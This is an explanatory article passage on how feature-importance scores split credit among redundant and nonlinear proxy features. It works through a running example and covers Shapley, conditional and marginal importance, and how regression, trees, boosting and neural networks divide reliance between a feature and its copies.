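# Redundant features and credit splitting in model attribution: how nonlinear proxies compete with the true signal

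## What importance scores measure and what a nonlinear proxy is

Feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number for its share in the model's predictions or accuracy. The inputs, called features, are usually the columns of a table in which every row is one case, such as a patient, a house or a loan application. The model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to rows with known outcomes, so that it can predict the outcome for a new row. Lenders use attributions to explain a refusal, biologists to choose which genes to test next, and engineers to find out why a model behaves unexpectedly. Some attributions concern a single prediction, others a model's performance over a whole dataset. Both kinds have a problem when several columns carry the same information, because the credit for one signal could go to any of them. The usual result is credit splitting, in which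 several features divide the importance that one of them would receive alone.

When features are redundant, a model can be accurate even though every feature has a low importance score. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) describes 569 breast masses by 30 features of their cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter, area and compactness, which is perimeter² / area − 1. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example from the Python library scikit-learn, trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on this dataset, and the forest classifies about 97% of unseen cases correctly. The example then shuffles one column at a time across the training rows, which destroys that column's link to the diagnosis, and measures the loss of accuracy. Shuffling any one column lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. These low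 scores don't show that the features are irrelevant, because a forest with a shuffled radius column still has perimeter and area.

### Why tables contain derived columns

Some redundancy is an accident of how data are recorded. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the examples of height recorded in both centimetres and inches, and of a quantity measured continuously but stored only as its mean and maximum.

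Much more of the redundancy is added deliberately through feature engineering, which means transforming a table's columns into new ones before fitting a model, such as ratios, logarithms, and averages over the last week and the last month. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight datasets from industrial applications and machine learning competitions, with the engineered columns that practitioners use. The median number of features is 261, against 10 to 23 in the five benchmark collections it is compared with. The table for predicting travel times in a navigation app has 1,026 columns, and the one for loan defaults has 696. A column count is only indirect evidence of redundancy, but the paper also plots the correlations between columns, and only one of the academic datasets in that comparison has patterns as complex as the industrial ones. The plots show linear correlation,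 so they miss some of the redundancy that matters here.

Language models now write many of these columns. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 15 methods in which a large language model proposes new features for a table, and *FAMOSE* (Burghardt, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that generates, tests and refines features by itself. Eight of the 15 methods follow a greedy rule, which keeps a new column if the predictive model's error on held-out data falls. A column can pass that test without containing any new information, just by supplying a function, such as a ratio, that the model would otherwise have to learn.

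### The running example and the kinds of proxy

A very small table is enough to study the problem. Let Z and W be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be

Y = Z + W + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of both. Z and W are informative features: they enter the process that generates the outcome. Now somebody adds a third column, C = Z³. C does not appear in the equation for Y, but it depends on Z, and that makes it a proxy, a feature that depends statistically on an informative feature without itself entering the process. Since the formula is nonlinear, C is a nonlinear proxy. It is also a copy, because the cube root of C gives back Z exactly.

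Z², by contrast, preserves the size of Z but loses its sign. Among rows with Z² = 4, Z is +2 as often as −2, so the average outcome is zero, the same as everywhere else, and Z² alone doesn't help predict this Y. Whether a transformation loses information depends on the feature's range as well as the formula. An age or a radius is never negative, so it can be recovered exactly from its square.

A third kind of proxy contains noise. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) uses the proxy Q = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)·U, where U is another independent standard normal variable and ρ is the correlation between Q and Z. Q is like a second, imperfect measurement of Z, and no formula recovers Z from it. A noisy proxy can also be nonlinear, such as Z³ plus an error.

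Products of features, such as the column ZW, are the least obvious case. ZW by itself doesn't help predict Y, because flipping the signs of both Z and W reverses Z + W but leaves the product unchanged. If W is also available, dividing ZW by W gives Z, so ZW is then as good as Z.

Analysts usually look for redundant columns with the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. For Z and Z³, the covariance is E[Z⁴] = 3 and the variance of Z³ is E[Z⁶] = 15, so the correlation is 3/√15, or about 0.77. A linear function of Z³ therefore explains only 60% of the variance of Z, although Z³ determines Z completely. A filter that removes one of any two columns with a correlation above 0.9 would keep both. For Z and Z², the covariance is E[Z³] = 0, so the correlation is zero even though one column is a function of the other. Rank correlation, which compares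 only the order of the values, is 1 for Z and Z³ but still 0 for Z and Z².

Linear correlation can also miss a nonlinear relationship between a feature and the outcome. In *Model independent feature attributions*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) simulated an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the squares of features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a feature whose square had one of the larger weights, the best straight-line fit explained about 0.4% of the outcome's variance. They recommend dependence measures such as distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that mutual information has the same property.

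### Four definitions of importance

Most importance scores have two steps. The first assigns a value to every set of features, and the second turns those values into one number per feature. A natural value for a set S is the share of the outcome's variance that the features in S can explain:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | S]).

Here E[Y | S] is the average outcome among rows with given values of the features in S. It is the best possible prediction from S under squared error, and v(S) is the variance of that prediction across rows. Equivalently, v(S) is how much the smallest achievable squared error falls when a predictor can use S instead of only a constant. The predictor can be any function of S, so v(S) depends only on the data, not on a fitted model.

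In the running example, v is 1 for Z, C or W alone. It is also 1 for Z and C together, because neither adds anything to the other. It is 2 for any set that contains W and at least one of Z and C. No set can explain the variance of the noise.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define four kinds of importance from these values:

- Marginal importance is v({j}), the variance that feature j explains when it is the only feature available.
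- Conditional importance is v(all features) − v(all features except j), the variance that j adds once everything else is known.
- Shapley importance is the variance that j adds on average, over every order in which one could reveal the features.
- Structural importance is 1 if no function of the other features gives the same best prediction as the full set, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. With p features, its formula is

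Shapley(j) = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for applying it to explained variance when inputs depend on one another. It is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the value of the full set, features that always add the same amount get the same share, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

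Three features can appear in six orders. Z adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before C and 0 in the other three, because C has already supplied the information. The Shapley value of Z is the average, 0.5. C also gets 0.5 by the same calculation, and W gets 1 because it adds 1 in every order.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
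| C = Z³ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Z and W have the same variance and the same coefficient in the equation for Y, and without C each scores 1 under all four definitions. Adding C puts W first under both conditional and Shapley importance, although nothing about Z or Y has changed. Under marginal importance, Z and W still tie, but C also gets a full score. Z and C have equal scores in every column of the table. Owen and Prieur prove that two features linked by a one-to-one function always have equal Shapley values.

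The conditional importances of 0 for Z and C mean that either feature can be deleted without loss as long as the other stays. Deleting both loses half of the explainable variance. Structural importance sounds like the definition most likely to find the true feature, but it also gives Z a 0 because Z + W equals ∛C + W in every row that can occur. This problem does not arise in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations, where the correlation within a pair of features never exceeds 0.9 and there are no exact copies.

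Other proxies produce different patterns of scores. Each row of the next table replaces C with a different column and lists the scores for Z, the added column and W, in that order.

| Added column | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z³ | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Z² | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Q with ρ = 0.9 | 1, 0.81, 1 | 0.19, 0, 1 | 0.595, 0.405, 1 |
| ZW | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.33, 0.83 |

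The square is harmless for this outcome. The noisy proxy takes ρ²/2 of Shapley value away from Z. This agrees with the result in Cho and Joseph (2026). *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* derives shares of the total of 1/2 − ρ²/4 for Z, 1/2 for W and ρ²/4 for the proxy. Conditional importance gives the noisy proxy zero, but it gives Z only 0.19, about a fifth of what W gets. The product explains nothing alone, but any two of the three columns determine the third, so every conditional importance drops to zero even though the columns together still explain everything that can be explained.

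All of these scores are for a predictor that can be any function. If the predictor must be a linear combination of the columns, C is no longer a perfect substitute for Z. The marginal scores for Z, C and W become 1, 0.6 and 1, the conditional scores 0.4, 0 and 1, and the Shapley values 0.7, 0.3 and 1. A restriction can also raise the proxy's score. Raskutti and colleagues take a feature X spread evenly between −1 and 1, add the column X², and let the outcome equal X². The column X² contains no information beyond X, but a linear model cannot predict the outcome at all without it. How much a nonlinear proxy matters therefore depends partly on which functions the model can represent.

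Different fields use different names for these quantities. According to Cho and Joseph, conditional importance equals, up to a scaling factor, the total Sobol' index used by engineers who study computer simulations, and it is what LOCO ("leave one covariate out") estimates in machine learning. Those engineers call Shapley importance the "Shapley effect", and in linear regression it is called LMG, after its authors' initials.

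Which definition to use depends on the decision. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen suggest marginal importance for judging whether a cheap measurement would do on its own, conditional importance for deciding whether to pay for one more measurement, and Shapley importance for dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing. They add that positive Shapley credit for a proxy is not an error, since Shapley importance shares credit by definition. That seems right, but it also means that a Shapley ranking does not identify which features generate the outcome.

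### What a model uses and what predicts the outcome

Suppose three analysts each fit a model. The first model is Z + W, the second is ∛C + W, and the third is (Z + ∛C)/2 + W. Because C equals Z³ on every row, the three models make identical predictions, and no test set can distinguish them. But they compute different functions. If Z changes while C is held fixed, the first model's prediction changes by the same amount as Z, the third's changes by half that amount, and the second's doesn't change.

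"How important is Z?" can therefore be a question about a particular model, with a different answer for each analyst, or about the data, with one answer for all three. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave this distinction its usual name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and illustrated it with health survey records of 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which fills in hidden features independently of the known ones, gave body mass index no credit. Another, which fills them in from their distribution given the known ones, gave it some credit because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

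Chen and colleagues defend both answers, each for its own purpose, with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model of loan defaults and ranked every applicant's features by each version. When they set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, the predicted risk fell much faster under the version that credits only features the model uses. In the second, they took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The version that spreads credit among correlated genes ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top.

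The set-up nearly guarantees the loan result, because success is measured against the model's own output. The gene result is more informative. It arises because a lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and may pick the wrong one. Spreading the credit across the group gives some to the right gene as well as its neighbours. This helps a laboratory choose candidates to test, but if the table contained an exact copy of the true gene, the two would receive equal scores.

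The words "marginal" and "conditional" do not correspond exactly to this distinction. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) links conditional measures to the structure of the data and marginal ones to the model's reliance. It classifies permutation importance, the shuffling score from the breast cancer example, as marginal. Marginal importance in the sense of v({j}), however, requires no model.

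People often compute a score on a fitted model and then treat it as a fact about the world. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the resulting error into two parts. The first is the gap between the importance in the population and the importance the fitted model would show on unlimited data. The second is the gap between the fitted model's importance on unlimited data and the estimate from a finite sample. More evaluation data shrinks only the second part. If a fitted model happens to use C and ignore Z, a precise measurement will show reliance on C and none on Z.

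Whether Z or C causes the outcome is a separate question, which depends on whether Y would change if someone changed the feature from outside. Raskutti and colleagues give a simple case in which causal and conditional importance differ. X determines M, and M determines Y, so changing X changes Y, but X adds nothing to a prediction that already uses M.

Harel and colleagues prove that no score with the Shapley properties can serve both the model and the data, even when the model is perfect and so agrees with the data on every outcome. With the noise removed, Z + W and ∛C + W are both perfect models. A score that is faithful to the model gives C zero in the first case and Z zero in the second. If the score for the data had to match the score for every perfect model, both features would need to score zero. Harel and colleagues show that the scores can all match only when every set of features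 has a value of zero.

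## How training divides reliance between a feature and its copies

Z + W and ∛C + W are equally accurate, so the learning algorithm determines which one an analyst gets. The result often depends on details that nobody chose with attributions in mind, such as a column's units or when training stops. Part of the splitting therefore happens before anyone computes an attribution.

### Exact copies in a linear model

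Suppose a table contains Z and a rescaled copy, kZ. A linear model predicts b₁Z + b₂(kZ), plus a term for W that doesn't affect the argument. When Z rises by one, the prediction rises by c₁ = b₁ through the first column and by c₂ = kb₂ through the copy. Every pair with c₁ + c₂ = 1 gives the same predictions, so least squares alone has no unique solution.

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared coefficients, which here is c₁² + c₂²/k². At the minimum, moving a little contribution from one column to the other leaves the penalty unchanged to first order, so 2c₁ = 2c₂/k² and the contributions are in the ratio 1 to k². With k = 2 and a weak penalty, the coefficients are about 0.2 and 0.4, and the larger column supplies 80% of the contribution. A stronger penalty shrinks the total contribution without changing the ratio.

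Gradient descent gives the same division even without a penalty. Each step changes a coefficient in proportion to the average product of its column and the current error. This product is always k times as large for kZ as for Z. If both coefficients start at zero, b₂ equals kb₁ throughout training, and the contributions are again 1 to k². If they start elsewhere, kb₁ − b₂ keeps its starting value, so a random start leaves a permanent random component in the division.

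A change of units alone can produce this effect. If a table lists height in both inches and centimetres, k is 2.54 and the centimetre column gets 87% of the contribution. Standardizing the columns (rescaling each to a variance of 1) makes the shares equal.

The lasso penalizes absolute values instead of squares, so its penalty is proportional to |c₁| + |c₂|/k. A unit of contribution through the copy adds 1/k times as much penalty as a unit through Z. If k is above 1, the solution with the smallest penalty puts the whole contribution on the copy, which is the larger column. If k is 1, all non-negative divisions have the same penalty, and the outcome depends on the software. Coordinate descent, a common algorithm, updates one coefficient at a time. If the coefficients start at zero, it gives the whole contribution to the column it visits first, because the remaining error is then not quite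 large enough to overcome the penalty on the other column.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, combines the two penalties. For identical columns the absolute penalty is indifferent between divisions and the squared penalty is lowest at equal coefficients, so the copies share equally. Near-copies get similar coefficients, which is known as the grouping effect. To see why, let X₁ and X₂ be standardized columns with correlation ρ and let both coefficients be positive. Minimize half the mean squared error, plus λ₁ times the sum of absolute coefficients, plus λ₂/2 times the sum of squares. Subtracting the two conditions for a minimum removes λ₁ and leaves

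λ₂(b₁ − b₂) = average of (X₁ − X₂) × error.

The typical size of X₁ − X₂ is √(2(1 − ρ)), and the typical error is no larger than the outcome's standard deviation s. The coefficients therefore differ by at most s√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂. With ρ = 0.99 and s = λ₂ = 1, the bound is about 0.14.

The lasso has no such guarantee, but it can still divide weight equally between correlated features. If the outcome is the average of two features with equal variances and a correlation below 1, then with unlimited data the lasso has a single solution, and by symmetry it gives both the same coefficient. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) therefore go too far in *The Attribution Impossibility* when they state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any positive correlation. Their claim is closer to what happens in finite samples with very strong correlation. Raskutti and colleagues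 simulated outcomes that depended equally on both members of several nearly identical pairs, and the lasso gave one member of each pair a coefficient of zero.

### Nonlinear proxies in a linear model

A linear model cannot take the cube root of C = Z³ to recover Z, so C is a weaker substitute for Z than a rescaled copy would be. But a fitted model need not split its reliance between Z and C 0.7 to 0.3, as the Shapley division does. With unlimited data, least squares gives Z a coefficient of 1 and C a coefficient of 0.

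Penalizing the coefficients makes the model rely on the proxy again. Suppose C is standardized and has a correlation of 0.775 with Z, and ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients of Z and C are 0.82 and 0.13. With λ = 1, they are 0.41 and 0.23. As λ grows further, the ratio of C's coefficient to Z's approaches 0.775.

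Early stopping has much the same effect. Gradient descent from zero quickly learns what Z and C have in common and only slowly learns the difference between them. Training time here is the number of steps times the step size, with small steps on half the mean squared error. At time 2 the coefficients on Z and C are 0.67 and 0.30, although the model already captures about 95% of the variance due to Z. By time 20 they are 0.99 and 0.01, so the model loses nearly all its reliance on the proxy while gaining only the last few points of accuracy.

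Whether the lasso uses C depends more on the scale of the columns than on the strength of the penalty. The lasso here minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients. If the columns are standardized, it never uses C. The penalty lowers the coefficient of Z by λ, which leaves an error of λZ. The covariance of C with that error is 0.775λ, and the lasso adds a column only if this covariance exceeds λ. Without standardization, C has a variance of 15 and a covariance of 3 with the outcome, while both are 1 for Z. The lasso then uses only C when λ is between 0.5 and 3, and both columns when λ is below 0.5.

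The order reverses when the outcome depends on Z² and the table contains that column, because a linear model then relies entirely on that column. Raskutti and colleagues also simulated a noisy version of this case, in which the outcome was a sum of squares of three features and the table included both each feature and its square plus a random error. The lasso assigned the importance to the noisy squares.

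### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the rows by a series of threshold questions and predicts the average outcome in each final group. The question "is Z at most 2?" separates the rows in the same way as "is Z³ at most 8?". Any strictly increasing transformation keeps the order of the rows, so it offers the same splits with the same reductions in error. Z and Z³ are therefore interchangeable in a tree, and C no longer has the disadvantage it had in a linear model. The software breaks the tie at random or by column order.

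Splits on the two columns can still divide new data slightly differently. Tree software often puts a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are 1 and 2 for Z, they are 1 and 8 for C. The threshold on Z is then 1.5, while the threshold on C is 4.5, which corresponds to Z = 1.65. A new row with Z = 1.6 is above the threshold on Z but below the threshold on C.

Squaring a feature that takes both positive and negative values does not preserve its order, and trees can then favour the squared column even though splits on the original would suffice. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the outcome is X². The best single split on X removes 31% of the outcome's variance, while the best split on X² removes 77%. A threshold on X cuts off only one tail of the distribution, while the matching threshold on X² cuts off both tails, which have the same average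 outcome. The resulting groups are also symmetric around zero, so X² gives the better split at every later step too. With unlimited data, a tree that picks the best split each time never uses X.

A tree can represent X² using X alone, by splitting on both sides of zero. How training divides reliance between X and X² therefore depends on how useful each column is at the algorithm's next step, as well as on what the finished model could represent.

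### Random forests and impurity importance

A random forest usually chooses each split from only a few randomly drawn columns. The number of columns drawn, K, strongly affects how the splits are divided among copies.

It also affects impurity importance, a score that many tree libraries report by default. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of rows are. For a numerical outcome, it is the variance. A split's score is the reduction in impurity, weighted by the share of rows that reach the split. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of all splits on that feature, averaged over the trees.

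*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) derives this score for categorical features, with one branch per category and unlimited data and trees. When K = 1, the algorithm picks every split column at random, and a feature's score is a weighted average of what it adds to each possible set of other features, with the same weights as in the Shapley formula. If we grouped the values of Z and W into categories and gave C the categories matching Z's, the scores of Z, C and W would be in the ratio 1 to 1 to 2. If we added another copy of Z, then Z and its two copies would each get a third of the signal they share.

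When each split considers more candidate columns (a larger K), good columns mask slightly worse ones. The thesis considers a feature X₁ that determines the outcome and a slightly noisy copy X₂. With K = 1, their importance scores are almost the same. With K = 2, both are candidates at every first split, and the tree always chooses X₁. That leaves nothing for X₂ to explain, so X₂ scores zero. Adding an irrelevant third column while keeping K = 2 makes X₂ important again, because one of the three possible pairs of candidates now leaves out X₁. X₂ is then used for the first split in a third of the trees and receives about a third of the importance.

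The thesis also applies the score to a seven-segment digital display, where the outcome is the digit and the features record which segments are lit. As K increases from 1 to 7, the most important segment's score rises from 0.658 to 0.835 bits, and the least important segment's score falls from 0.221 to 0.120 bits. The total stays at 3.321 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten digits.

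Exact copies cannot consistently mask each other if ties are broken at random. Raskutti and colleagues note that two identical columns can both get positive impurity importance, because different trees split on different copies. In a forest of 100 trees, with each first split equally likely to use either of two copies, each copy gets about 50 first splits, give or take 5. *The Attribution Impossibility* states informally that the ratio between copies approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, with deviations that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

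Actual forests often split importance less evenly. *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies* (2020) reports that some features had much higher importance than others they were correlated with, and attributes this to small differences in information or to chance. Masking fits the first explanation, because a tree picks the slightly better feature every time it compares the two directly. Chance should matter less in large forests.

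### Boosting

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds a fraction η of that tree's prediction. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when features are correlated, the one the algorithm happens to choose first gets a growing advantage over the others.

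In a simplified version of the mechanism, every step fits a straight line to one feature. Let features A and B have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the outcome be A plus noise.

1. The algorithm chooses A, whose fitted coefficient is 1, and adds ηA to the model. The remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise.
2. The gain from a feature is its squared covariance with that error. It is (1 − η)² for A and ρ²(1 − η)² for B, so the algorithm chooses A again.

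A's advantage in step 2 is a factor of 1/ρ², or 1.23 when ρ = 0.9. But A had the same advantage before step 1 because it is the informative feature. If the algorithm starts with B instead, the error becomes A − ηρB plus noise. Its covariance is 1 − ηρ² with A and only ρ(1 − η) with B, so the algorithm picks A next. When the outcome depends equally on both, Caraker and colleagues find that the algorithm alternates between them. Linear boosting therefore tends to correct an arbitrary first choice. Any lasting advantage must come from the trees. Caraker and colleagues point to threshold splits, interactions between levels of a deep tree, and the practice of hiding random columns from each tree.

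Their simulations show such an advantage. In groups of five equally important features with ρ = 0.9, the leading feature's share grew steadily with the number of sequential trees, but stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. In a model of about 15,000 sequential trees, the standard deviation of importance within a group was 17% of the mean for uncorrelated features and 28% at ρ = 0.95. For the averaged models, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.73 against 0.59 at ρ = 0.9, so overfitting may account for some of the difference.

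*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for this effect. If the model uses A first, the part of B that A does not already supply is B − ρA, which has variance 1 − ρ². The paper assumes that the numbers of splits on A and B are in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ², and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. A then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of B, which is 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. A proof checker has verified the derivation, but the split ratio is assumed, so only experiments can show whether real trees behave this way.

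Caraker and colleagues ran that experiment with the boosting library XGBoost on 2,000 rows with two groups of five features. They used 100 trees, η = 1 and 30 random seeds. The table gives the ratio of split counts within a group, followed by the values from the formula and from a corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²).

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split per tree | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
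| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1/(1 − αρ²), α = 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.18 |

The original formula predicts ratios that are far too high for strong correlations. The correction accounts for how a tree with a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. Splitting a standard normal variable at its median replaces it with two values, ±√(2/π), whose variance is 2/π, or about 0.64. The fitted α for such trees is 0.60, and the corrected formula describes them well from ρ = 0.7 upwards. The original formula also lets the ratio grow without limit, whereas the corrected ratio cannot exceed 2.5 when α = 0.6. For trees of depth 6 and 10, the ratio is already high at ρ = 0.3 and rises little after that, so most of their inequality comes from something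 other than correlation.

When only one of the correlated features is informative, boosting finds it fairly well. In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, with a noisy proxy at ρ = 0.9 and 5,000 rows. A tuned boosted model gave the proxy about 7% of the credit, under a version of the Shapley value that credits only what the model uses. Shapley importance computed from the data alone gives such a proxy 40.5%. The model relies little on the proxy because the proxy's noise gives the true feature a slight advantage in every direct comparison. Neither Z nor Z³ has such an advantage over the other in a boosted tree. If the software resolves ties by taking the earlier column, and every tree can use all columns, the model uses only whichever of the two comes first in the table.

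### Neural networks

Neural networks also learn by gradient descent, so a column's scale affects them as it affects a linear model. Standardizing the columns removes the difference in scale, but the columns still differ in how complicated a function the network must learn to use each one.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) draws on the distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability. It defines predictivity, for labels of +1 and −1, as the fraction of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, and it has no agreed mathematical definition. Different researchers have called a feature simple if it varies slowly with the input, if a model with few parameters can learn it, if a linear readout can recover it before training, or if it depends on only a few directions in the input.

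Early experiments found that networks could rely entirely on the simplest feature even when others also predicted the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data with several features, each sufficient to predict the label. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others left the distribution of the network's outputs unchanged. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and both parts indicated the label. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

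Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a related result for small networks. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the network depends mainly on the single direction that separates them, even when many complex features would also work. They then successfully trained further models on features that the earlier ones had left unused, which confirms that those features were still predictive.

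In the running example, these results suggest that a network would rely mostly on Z, because the outcome Z + W is linear in Z but depends on C through a cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. The preference would reverse if the outcome were Z³ + W, which is linear in C. A preference for simplicity is therefore not a preference for the true feature, since a column added in the right form can be simpler to use. These predictions are extrapolations, because the experiments used images and synthetic classification problems rather than a table with a feature and its cube.

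A derived column can also spare a network from having to learn an interaction. If an outcome depends on the product ZW, a network using Z and W separately must learn how they interact, whereas a column containing ZW supplies the product directly. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes evidence that transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, and adds that larger networks often favour simple solutions despite their greater capacity.

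The cause of the preference is still disputed. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which deeper networks relied more heavily on easily available features. It also reviews a theoretical analysis that found this bias unavoidable in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, but absent in linear models. That contrast cannot hold for exact copies, because gradient descent favours the larger column even in a linear model. The review also describes work that found a preference for simple functions in networks with random weights, before any training. If that is right, changing the training algorithm would not remove the preference for simple functions.

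In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain the preference for simple features by treating learning as a search for the shortest message that transmits the outcomes. The message has two parts, a description of the model and a description of its errors. A complex feature lengthens the first part but can shorten the second, and this reduction grows with the number of rows. They predict that a network uses a simple shortcut when data are scarce and switches to a more predictive, complex feature once there are enough rows for that feature to make the whole message shorter. In their semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an optimal compressor.

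Suppose the outcome is a complicated signal with variance 1 plus normal noise with variance 1, and a simple column has a correlation of 0.9 with the signal. A model that uses the simple column has an error variance of 1.19 instead of 1, so describing its errors takes an extra ½ log₂ 1.19, or about 0.125 bits per row. If the model that uses the complicated signal takes 100 more bits to describe, the switch to it would occur at about 800 rows. For an exact copy, the saving per row is zero, so on this theory no amount of data would move a network away from the column that needs the simpler function.

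## How Shapley values divide credit among copies

Training determines whether a model relies on Z, on its copy C = Z³, or on both. Shapley values may reflect how much the model relies on each, or they may split the credit evenly regardless. The result depends on how the method fills in the features it treats as unknown.

### Filling in hidden features

The Shapley importance defined earlier divides the variance that features explain across a whole dataset. To explain a single prediction, Shapley values instead divide the gap between that prediction and the average prediction. The value v(S) of each set of features S is now the expected prediction when only those features are known. Most models require a number in every column, so computing v(S) means filling in the columns outside S and averaging the resulting predictions.

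Let f be the model, x_S the known values in the row to be explained, and X_rest the hidden features. Two versions are in common use:

- Conditional Shapley values use v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]. They fill in the hidden features from rows that have the same known values.
- Interventional Shapley values use v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. They fill in the hidden features from randomly chosen rows, whatever the known values are.

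Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, note that interventional Shapley values are also called "marginal" and conditional ones "observational". This use of "marginal" is unrelated to marginal importance, v({j}).

For a row with Z = 2, C = 8 and W = 1, the model Z + W predicts 3, and its average prediction is 0. If only C is known, the conditional v({C}) is 2, because every row with C = 8 has Z = 2. The interventional version still draws Z at random, so its v({C}) is 0. The table gives the resulting credits for three models that make the same prediction on every possible row.

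| Model | Interventional credit for Z, C, W | Conditional credit for Z, C, W |
|---|---|---|
| Z + W | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| ∛C + W | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (Z + ∛C)/2 + W | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The interventional credits follow the split that training produced. The conditional credits are the same for all three models because they depend only on predictions for rows that can occur. If all features were independent, the interventional and conditional credits would be equal.

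### Exact copies each get 1/m of the credit

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that the even split in the right-hand column holds for any number of copies. Let R₁, …, Rₘ each be an invertible function of one underlying variable Z, and let the model read only R₁, so that f = g(R₁). For a row with values r₁, …, rₘ, the proof goes as follows.

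1. With nothing known, v(∅) = E[g(R₁)], the average prediction.
2. Any single Rⱼ determines Z, and Z determines R₁. The expected prediction is therefore g(r₁) as soon as one of the features is known, and further features don't change it.
3. In any order of revealing the features, whichever comes first adds g(r₁) − E[g(R₁)], and the others add zero.
4. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets (g(r₁) − E[g(R₁)])/m.

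Adding nine invertible transformations of Z to the table reduces Z's credit in the example row from 2 to 0.2. W keeps its credit of 1 and so ranks above Z, although the model is the same.

Step 2 requires only that Z determines the prediction, so it doesn't matter which copy the model reads. The result also holds if the model adds a term for an independent feature such as W, because a feature's Shapley value in a sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game, and copies of Z contribute nothing to the game for W.

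*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs X₁ and does not use X₂. The conditional credit for X₂ is still x₁/2 − 1/4, which is half the difference between the prediction and its average. This is +1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The interventional credit for X₂ is zero.

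### Correlated proxies and reversed signs

A proxy can get conditional credit without being an exact copy. Let the model read only B, so f = g(B), and let R be another column. If R comes before B, it moves the expected prediction from E[g(B)] to E[g(B) | R = r]. If R comes after B, it adds nothing, since the prediction is already known. Mohseni and colleagues average the two orders and get

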